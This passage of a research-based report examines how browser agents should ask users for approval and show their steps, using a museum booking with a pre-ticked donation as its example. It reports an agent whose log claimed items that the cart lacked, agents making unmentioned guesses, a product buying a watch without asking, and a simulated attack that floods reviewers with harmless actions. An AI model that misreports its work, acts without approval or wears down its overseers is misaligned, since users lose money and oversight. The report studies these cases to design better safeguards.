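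But one of the eight also said that they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge the prompt with a stated consequence. At that pace, the five prompts in the museum booking would take almost three minutes, and many people could book the tickets faster by hand. Users would probably answer the simpler prompts, such as "select 12 December", more quickly because they require no thought, but after four such prompts, users may also approve the fifth without thinking.

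### How repeated prompts wear out attention

Users can already be in the habit of accepting prompts before an agent shows its first one. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think people had become so used to these agreements that they blindly accepted anything similar.

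An agent's prompt could have the same problem if it looks like a cookie banner. But the experiment compared versions of one dialog and didn't test how a person's response changes over many prompts, so it doesn't show how many prompts are too many.

People who use agents report similar habits. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, questioned 16 of them before a study of permissions. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. The group was small and described its own behaviour, but the answers suggest that tired users may turn off the prompts for good, which is worse than approving one action unread.

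Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation with no human reviewers to model how such fatigue could make frequent prompts less safe than occasional ones. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A scoring system then rated each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a simulated reviewer.

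The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach a set capacity. Each further review then lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything | Share of actions to review for the best result | Dangerous actions that then get through |
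|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

The reviewer did best when the system showed it only some of the actions, even though some dangerous ones then ran automatically. As Turan acknowledges, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The assumption may also be wrong in its details. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas someone who answers two prompts a day has time to rest. It also starts out perfect, while Hossain and colleagues' participants approved many bad actions within their first dozen. Designers therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many prompts to show, but the simulation does show that, if reviewers tire, even a harmless prompt answered correctly makes later mistakes more likely.

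An attacker could exploit the reviewer's workload by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time if the system sends 88% of routine actions for review. It fails if the system sends only 26%, though a longer stream of harmless actions eventually overwhelms the reviewer in that case too.

### Sorting actions by risk

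To ask less often without missing the purchase, the agent needs some way to separate risky actions from harmless ones. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a set of 4,939 labelled actions from 193 real websites for training and testing software that does this. They use three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Following a link, typing a review without posting it |
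| Low | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| High | Serious or irreversible effects, which may involve other people, money or the law | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for every action that changed something. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do. Three reviewers then checked the labels.

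A product could ask the user about high-risk actions only, or about low-risk ones as well. Asking about both would produce about three times as many prompts on these pages, since the set contains 1,108 high-risk and 2,284 low-risk actions. The ratio could be quite different in ordinary browsing, because the annotators were searching for actions that change something.

Zheng and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on part of the set. Without special training, the best models classified only about 60% of actions correctly. OpenAI's o3 identified between 26% and 51% of high-risk actions, depending on the group of websites and whether it worked from text or screenshots. GPT-4o mini identified more, up to 79%, but in the test where it reached 79%, it identified only 22% of low-risk actions.

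Training on Zheng and colleagues' examples raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which it had not seen in training.

These results date from July 2025, and the models that consumer agents use in October 2026 are considerably stronger, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do. Zheng and colleagues' standard is still useful. They want software to catch close to 100% of high-risk actions, because even at 95%, one in 20 would run without a prompt.

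Some of the errors would cause needless prompts instead. Models rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it didn't necessarily place an order. They also rated intermediate steps in a passport application as high-risk, when only the final "Submit" had a lasting effect. An agent that did this would interrupt its user on every page of a long form, and the user might have stopped paying attention by the last one.

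People may disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 coding actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 of them safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a single threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

A risk level also doesn't show whether the user wants the action. The museum purchase is high-risk with or without the donation. The browser can use the risk level to decide to stop before "Continue", but the user still needs the details to decide what to do next.

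### Fixed rules first, then a model

A cheaper approach is to use a model only for actions that simple rules can't settle. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that does this. Its developers give every kind of action one of three tags:

- Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run without a prompt.
- Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval.
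- Actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, go to a language model, which decides whether to ask the user.

The rules save time and are predictable, but they leave the hardest decisions to the model. Most purchases, messages and deletions on a website end with a button click. In the museum booking, the rules alone can't determine whether the agent should stop at "Continue", so the user's protection depends on the model recognising the purchase.

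Mozannar and colleagues also asked 12 people to use the prototype for an hour, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a cart, which Zheng and colleagues class as low-risk. Four wanted approval before payments. Two found the number of prompts about right, and two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary. The study was too small to determine the best default, but a setting that requires approval only for high-risk actions would have removed the most common complaint.

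Five of the 12 users wanted the agent to stop and ask more questions when their request was vague, for example about their budget or diet before it recommended a restaurant. Such questions let users shape the result, whereas at an "add to cart" prompt users mostly confirm what they have already said.

### Approving a plan once

Magentic-UI also shows its user a plan before it starts. The user can edit the steps, and the agent begins only after they accept. If the agent later needs a new plan, it asks again. Participants often used this stage to add preferences that the agent couldn't have guessed. Misunderstandings are easy to correct at this stage because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

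For the museum, the plan might be "Open the museum's website, choose two tickets for 12 December and complete the booking." The user would accept it because it is what they asked for. It doesn't mention the donation because the agent hasn't opened the form yet. A plan can also be too general to reveal much. In three of Mozannar and colleagues' four sets of test tasks, half of the plans had no more than two steps.

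Accepting a plan should not count as approving the actions in it that commit the user to something. A booking in Magentic-UI would normally need one approval for the plan and, if the model flags the click, a second for "Continue". Three participants complained when the agent asked them to approve a change of plan they had just requested. The software could skip that prompt, because the user has already made the decision.

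### When to check a long task

Some tasks involve dozens of steps before anything irreversible happens. If an agent fills a cart with ingredients for a dinner, asking only before payment would leave an early mistake undiscovered until the end. Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. Their formula uses four costs, based on how people in their first study dealt with errors:

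1. The user looks at the current result and confirms that it is right.
2. If it is wrong, the user inspects the steps in order until they find the first error.
3. The user tells the agent how to correct it.
4. The agent redoes that step and the ones after it.

Suppose a task has N steps and the user has verified the first i. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time from there to a correct finish. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

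```
T(i, j) = time to confirm
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j)
        + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
            P(the first error is at step m)
            × [ time to inspect steps i+1 to m
              + time to correct step m
              + time to redo steps m to j
              + V(m-1) ]
```

The second line covers the case where the user finds nothing wrong and the agent continues from step j. The rest covers an error at each possible step. The probability that the first error is at step m is the chance that step m fails multiplied by the chances that the earlier steps since the last check succeeded. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible j. V(N) is zero because nothing remains after the last step has passed its check, and a program can work backwards from there to find the best schedule.

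As an invented example, suppose an agent has to put two products in a cart and gets each one right 80% of the time. Confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. The calculation leaves out the time to explain a correction. The user has to correct every error no matter when they find it, so that time doesn't affect the choice of schedule.

Start with the second product, after the user has verified the first. If it is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the user inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it and has to check again:

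```
V(1) = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 20 + V(1))
V(1) = 12.5 seconds
```

Checking after each product means going through this twice, so the expected total is 25 seconds. With a single check at the end, call the expected total E:

```
E = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 40 + E) + 0.16 × (10 + 20 + 12.5)
E = 26 seconds
```

The first bracket covers an error in the first product, after which the agent has to redo both steps and the user starts again. The second covers a correct first product and a wrong second one, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Checking twice is one second faster than checking once. If the agent gets each product right 90% of the time, two checks take a total of 16.7 seconds and one takes 14.4, so a single check at the end is better.

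Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. When accuracy per step was 70% or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had only one check, at the end. A schedule that suits today's agent may therefore include too many checks once a better model replaces that agent.

### Testing the schedule with users

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each participant tried both arrangements on all three.

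People finished in an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them, a 13.5% reduction. When the agent made its error early, the checks cut the time by about 29%. They made little difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% to the time when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

The saving applies to tasks that go wrong, because the agent made an error in all six trials used in the comparison for each participant. A seventh trial had no error, so that participants wouldn't always expect one. When an agent makes no mistakes, extra checks can only add time. At the accuracy levels Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, so the average saving in practice would be smaller.

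The formula also assumes that users notice every error when they check. In the first study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The formula's biggest limitation for approval prompts is that it counts only time. Redoing a step can fix a wrong item in a cart, but not the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. In the museum booking, the formula could put its only check after the purchase.

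Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A prompt before payment, for example, protects the user from an unwanted purchase, while occasional checks during a long task stop the agent from wasting time on a mistake. The occasional checks could become rarer as agents improve, but the prompt before payment should stay.

### Standing permissions with limits

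Even one prompt per purchase becomes tiresome if the user buys the same thing every week. A standing permission lets them approve similar actions in advance. The usual "Always Allow" button is risky because it covers too much. A user who clicks it to let an agent email a brochure to a customer may also have allowed it to email any file to anyone.

ConLeash, Li and colleagues' system, offers narrower permissions. It handles calls to named tools, such as email and file storage, that agents reach through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It describes each call by the resources the call uses, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has, such as reading or deleting. When the user approves a call, ConLeash offers a choice of how broad the permission should be. For a file search, the choices might be the current file or everything in its folder.

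Later calls run without a prompt if they stay within the permission in all four respects. If the agent searches a different folder or tries to delete a file, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also write absolute rules, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients", which override any permission they have given.

Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons in a study of 16 people. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Existing permissions covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

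These results show that people like limited permissions and will use them, but not that they choose sensible limits. Someone who picks "everything in this folder" without remembering what it contains has still given the agent too much access. ConLeash also uses a language model to interpret each call, so a misreading can cause a needless prompt or let through a call that should have been stopped.

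Applying the idea to clicks would be harder, because the browser would first have to build an action record from the form and then compare it with the permission. For regular visits to the museum, a user might agree to this:

> Book up to two tickets at a time at citymuseum.example, for no more than £40 per booking. No donations or newsletter sign-ups. Valid until 31 December.

A £38.00 booking for two tickets would then go ahead without a prompt. The £43.00 booking would exceed the price limit and break the rule on donations, so the agent would have to ask. ConLeash can't yet express limits such as "allow for today", so the expiry date would need additional software.

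A permission like this is only as reliable as the record the browser checks. Irshad and colleagues' routine records the museum's amount as 2 and leaves out the extras, so the browser would treat the £43.00 booking as permitted and submit it without asking. If the browser can't read a value that the permission limits, it should treat the booking as outside the permission and show the prompt.

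## Showing the agent's steps during and after a task

No approval prompt appears when a standing permission covers a purchase, or when the agent fails to recognise that an action is binding. The user then has to check the trace for the agent's mistakes. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, which a product shows as text, summaries, screenshots or a live view. It can't stop a payment that has already gone through, but a user who spots an unintended museum donation there can ask for a refund the same afternoon, instead of finding the donation on a bank statement weeks later.

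### What each display leaves out

For the museum booking, the common displays would help a user notice some things and miss others:

| Display | What a user could notice | What a user could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step list, with a line for each action | A wrong date, or a visit to the wrong site | The donation, because the agent never clicked on it |
| Grouped summary, such as "Filled in the booking form" | How far the agent has got | Every value in the form |
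| Live view of the browser | The ticked boxes, while they are on the screen | Anything that happens while the user looks away |
| Highlight around the agent's next target | That the agent is about to press "Continue" | The rest of the page |
| Screenshots | The ticked boxes, after the event | Anything outside the picture or between two pictures |
| Final report | A surprising total | Extras and guesses that the agent doesn't mention |

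Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, combines all of these except the highlight. Its text trace lists each action under a step of the plan. The user can collapse a group of actions into a summary, or click an icon beside an action to open the matching screenshot. Another panel shows the live browser, and the answer appears at the end.

Designers also have to decide how much detail to put in each line. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, built a design tool that can show the same action as "scroll", as "Scroll down to find the cappuccino in the menu", or with the agent's reason for scrolling. They treat keeping the history as a separate choice. Without a saved history, users who step away during a task can't go back and see the steps they missed.

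### A log of three items and a cart of two

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes, all using Magentic-UI or displays based on it. Each study had 12 participants, but eight people took part in both of the first two, so the results come from 28 people. Every participant worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, so they probably know more about agents than the average user.

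In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and missed many mistakes. The easiest task, adding a pizza to a restaurant's cart, went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added all three items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Another task was to save a list of every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent didn't scroll to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. The agent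 also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

The person who ordered the fries needed to see the cart. A more detailed log would not have helped, because the log was wrong. Ordinary code could read the cart after each change and show its contents beside the agent's claim. The recipe and aquarium mistakes need a different solution, because they came from a step the agent didn't take and from guesses it made along the way, and a list of completed actions has no obvious place to show either.

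Nine of the 12 participants found the text, plans or screenshots wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. Eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, when they would have to read the whole log at once. Some people also saw a warning sign and ignored it. For example, one noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if the person and the agent together reached a wrong result. Everyone used the same display, so the counts can't show how many of these mistakes people would have caught with a better trace.

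### Three shorter traces

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants imagined that they had returned to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. They could always open the full trace as well.

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
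- The Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had fulfilled. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) |
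|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s | 2.08 |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. But participants' explanations suggest why the Flowchart did badly. Six people who accepted wrong answers, with one display or another, said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the museum booking would invite the same mistake, because a careful person would take every step in it.

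The Specification directs attention to the result instead, but some participants lost track of how the agent had reached it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display. The full Magentic-UI trace came last in the preference ranking, with an average rank of 3.00, but participants who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail. People seem to know that the detail is useful but not want to read it.

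### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The final interface combined the Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

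Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results. A value of 0 means no difference, and they treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The sign shows the direction, so a negative value for time means that people were faster. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary trace:

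```
difference:              229.6 - 270.8 = -41.2 seconds
typical spread:          61.7 seconds
difference / spread:     -0.67
small-sample correction: -0.65
```

The correction is needed because small samples tend to exaggerate this kind of figure. The main results were:

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
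| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | -0.29 | -1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | -1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. With so few people, even the 41-second saving could be due to chance.

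Judging by the published averages, participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new interface, they were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71).

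Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised participants' confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. In the museum booking, an agent that wrongly reported "no extras added" would get a tick beside "nothing extra". The study didn't include a version without ticks, so other parts of the interface may have raised confidence too. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

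The experiment may understate the benefit of the new interface because participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves regardless of which display they had. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

A live view seems to protect users better, because they can see the museum's ticked boxes before the agent presses the button. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 22 people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 mock websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. To supervise, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its text beside the browser. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval,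 or skip the task if they disagreed.

Supervising the agent helped people avoid the kind of trick the museum uses. When a site had preselected a harmful option, 33.3% of people working alone avoided it, compared with 80.0% of those supervising the agent. For confusingly worded tick boxes, the figures were 45.5% and 81.8%. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten of the 16 patterns, the same for four and lower for two. One of those two was unnecessary account registration, which 40.0% of people avoided when working alone and 25.0% avoided when supervising. Each percentage comes from only about half of the participants.

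Watching the agent may not fully explain why people avoided the tricks. When Operator worked unsupervised, it stopped to ask for confirmation on both the preselected option and the confusing tick box. Tang and colleagues observed that supervisors almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, but otherwise mostly accepted what it did. People also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't noticed it. Someone buying museum tickets who ended the task this way would avoid the donation but would not get the tickets.

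Supervising the agent also drew people's attention away from the rest of the page, because they followed the agent's path. They reported not noticing any manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One participant explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

Eight participants described switching between the text and the browser, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, such as whether it picked a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that this guessing used up attention people needed for the page.

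Participants also felt less in control. They were happy for the agent to fill in forms and find settings, but not to choose between several reasonable products without asking. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three options and wait for a decision.

Tang and colleagues recommend putting explanations and highlights on the page itself to reduce the switching. That should help, but highlighting only "Continue" would draw the user's eye away from the donation box. The browser could highlight both, using the same list of preset values it needs for an approval prompt.

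### A map of the finished task

A diagram can be more useful than the Flowchart results suggest if it shows where information went. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Flow, which turns a finished task into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or adding rows to a spreadsheet, and the lines show which results each operation used. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step. A language model draws the graph, but it may use only operations that match tool calls in the agent's trace.

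Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks with or without the graph. Either way, they had the agent's progress checklist, its final message and the files or posts it had produced. They judged the outcome correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

The advantage depended on the mistake:

| Mistake in the finished task | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
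|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One group of books never reached its own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

A missing sheet appears in the graph as a missing branch, and one participant found the error by counting the branches. But the graph looks the same whether or not a town on someone's CV exists, so the user has to read the CV to catch that mistake.

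People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the graph against both the original request and the spreadsheet. In sessions with the graph, people who made such comparisons were right in 11 of 13 sessions, while those who looked at the graph and the output separately were right in 4 of 8. In sessions without the graph, people who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so telling everyone to do it might not help as much.

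Every task in the experiment contained a mistake, so someone who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score, and the results don't include any false alarms. The tasks also used named tools such as Slack and Google Sheets. For the museum, the graph would have to show what the form sent rather than what the agent clicked. It could then branch from "Continue" to the tickets, the donation and the newsletter.

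### How much people will read

Participants in these studies asked for more explanation but also complained about its length, sometimes in the same interview. Liang and colleagues interviewed 12 technology-company employees about agent design. One warned against overwhelming users with unnecessary information, but also wanted a confirmation to contain everything needed to make a decision. A participant in the dark-patterns study wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of displaying a long article of its thoughts.

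Even professionals don't always read what an agent shows them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Two-thirds of those surveyed said they check the agent's displayed reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. But 42.1% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information. One interviewee thought that following the reasoning too closely turned a person from a user of AI into a maintainer of it.

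These people mostly supervise agents that write code, and they can also inspect the finished code. Someone booking museum tickets has less practice at reading logs and less reason to learn.

Nevertheless, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. One interviewee described reasoning that disappeared as soon as the final answer arrived. It is reasonable to want a record without routinely reading it, because it may be needed if something goes wrong. Designers should therefore save the full trace and decide separately how much of it to display.

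No single level of detail will please everyone. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to rank the three short displays and the full trace, each of the four was ranked first by at least one person and last by at least one other. A setting for the amount of detail would accommodate these preferences, but a user who chooses the short version may still hide the one step that went wrong.

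While the agent is working, users need to know only which stage it has reached, whether it is waiting for them, and whether it has changed its plan. Three people in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a clearer view of how the new plan differed from the old one.

### A short report with the evidence underneath

The choice between full detail and a readable summary is partly a choice about what to summarise. A summary of the agent's actions hides the donation however well someone writes it. A summary of the outcome can include the donation in one line. After the museum booking, the report might read:

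> I booked 2 standard adult tickets for 12 December, assuming that was the ticket type you wanted. The total paid was £43.00, according to the museum's confirmation page. The booking also includes a £5.00 donation and a newsletter sign-up, as the site had already ticked both boxes. I didn't find any refund terms.

Each line would open the matching screenshot and the step in the full trace, so a user who doubts the total can check it without reading the rest. The first line comes from the museum's page, not from the agent's memory of what it did. Checking the page this way would also have revealed the missing item in the restaurant cart.

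"Assumed" is there because many mistakes began with a guess the agent didn't mention. Participants liked seeing assumptions in the Specification, and two used them to find errors. Some became suspicious when the list was short or empty, which is sensible because the software that writes it can also miss assumptions. "Not found" keeps users from mistaking a gap for a success. One participant said they would rank the Specification first because it was the only short display that showed what the agent couldn't find.

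The report has no green ticks. A tick would be justified where code has compared the confirmation page with the request, for example to check the date. Where the only evidence is the agent's own account, "according to the agent" is more accurate than a tick.

Nobody has tested this four-line summary. The confidence results are a reason for caution, since people may trust a tidy summary even more than a page of ticks. The summary would also fail if the software overlooked the donation, because few users would open the evidence beneath it if it looked complete.

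### When the user can't see the screen

Blind users can't use a live view or a screenshot with a yellow highlight unless the software also describes it in text. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study who expressed a preference favoured the visual displays, though one said text explanations could be useful for people with screen readers. None of the studies in this section describes a test with blind users, so there is no evidence here of how well blind users can supervise an agent with any of these displays.

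The step list and the final report are the easiest displays to adapt because they are already text. The Specification's coloured symbols would need words such as "met", "unknown" and "contradicted". A graph like Trace2Flow's would need a written version that includes the connections, for example "adds rows to Sheet 2, using the list of fiction books". Descriptions of the page could come from the accessibility tree, but an unlabelled button would be as unclear in the trace as it is on the website.

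Text also takes longer to hear than to glance at. A sighted user can skip twenty routine lines in a second, while a screen reader that announces every click would interrupt whatever else the user was doing. The browser should announce only that the agent needs an answer, has changed its plan or has finished. The remaining steps can go under headings, which screen-reader users can jump between. The line about the donation should come near the top of the report, so that the user hears it before they stop listening.

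## What consumer browser agents show their users

In late 2026, someone who wants an agent to book museum tickets can choose from products by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Microsoft. The range of products changes quickly. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025 but scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers an earlier product that operated a remote browser, now begins with a notice that the product is no longer available.

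OpenAI has moved browsing into ChatGPT itself, in three forms:

- The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and comes with most paid plans.
- The built-in browser is part of the ChatGPT desktop app.
- A Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, including on sites where they are already signed in.

OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that users of the desktop version can type "@" in a chat to choose between the built-in browser, Chrome and a tool that controls other programs on the computer. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension with a side panel for instructions. It is available on all paid plans but still in beta in Chrome, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

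The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* names Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini side panel in Chrome and the AI features in Microsoft Edge as competitors. There is less evidence about what these products show before they act than there is for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the detailed comparison below covers only those two companies. Google's developer guide describes how an application can wait for the user's confirmation, but that doesn't establish what Gemini in Chrome displays. In the test Iqbal describes, Comet sometimes bought a watch without asking, though Perplexity may have changed this since.

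*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 let users limit what the agent could access. The systems included many kinds of agents, so these counts don't show how many browser agents ask before making a purchase.

### What the companies describe

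The table compares two of OpenAI's browsers with Claude in Chrome. Its main sources are OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. "Not stated" means OpenAI's help page for that browser doesn't cover the point. "Unclear" means Anthropic's descriptions don't settle it.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | ChatGPT built-in browser | Claude in Chrome |
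|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the description | 28 November 2026 | July 2026 | 30 August 2026 for the permission modes; some other details undated |
| Before a purchase | Asks in the chat | Not stated | Asks |
| Before a message or deletion | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse | Not stated | Asks in manual mode; in automatic mode, a risk check decides |
| Before a sign-in | Pauses and shows a secure form | The user signs in on the page | Asks before entering sensitive information |
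| Plan approved first | Not stated | Not stated | Yes in March 2026; unclear since |
| Site permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the user can watch | Progress in the chat, and the live site on request | The same page as the agent | The page in their own Chrome |
| Who writes the prompt | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

The last row matters most for the museum booking, because a model that overlooked the donation may also leave it out of the prompt.

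### Booking through ChatGPT's cloud browser

Suppose the user gives the cloud browser the museum request and closes their laptop. ChatGPT keeps working, and by default it asks for permission before it opens a new website. The user can change this setting:

| Setting | What happens at a new website |
|---|---|
| Always ask | The user reviews the request |
| Auto approve | ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe |
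| Always allow | ChatGPT opens the site without asking, which OpenAI advises against |

Users can also allow or block particular sites, and those choices override the general setting. These settings don't replace approval for what OpenAI calls consequential actions, so a user who has allowed citymuseum.example should still get a prompt before ChatGPT buys anything there. This separation is sensible, because a person can trust a museum's website without wanting to donate to the museum.

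OpenAI's examples of consequential actions include confirming a booking and making a payment, so the museum's "Continue" button should qualify. But ChatGPT first has to recognise that "Continue" completes a booking, and OpenAI says only that it designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation, not that it always will. Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* describes a broader rule, in which ChatGPT also asks before submitting a form. That would cover the museum click even if ChatGPT mistook it for a step to another page. OpenAI's help page doesn't include form submission among its examples.

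The prompt appears in the chat, where the museum's code can't alter it, but OpenAI doesn't describe what it contains. A prompt such as "Shall I confirm the booking for £43.00?" would be consistent with OpenAI's help page, but the user would not learn about the donation or the newsletter.

Paying may give the user another chance to notice. OpenAI tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation, and warns that they may have to complete some transactions themselves. In that case, the user opens the remote browser and takes control. A user who takes over while the booking form is on the screen can see both ticked boxes, but one who takes over on a later page that shows only a total and card fields probably can't. If the museum has already saved the user's card, the user may never need to take over.

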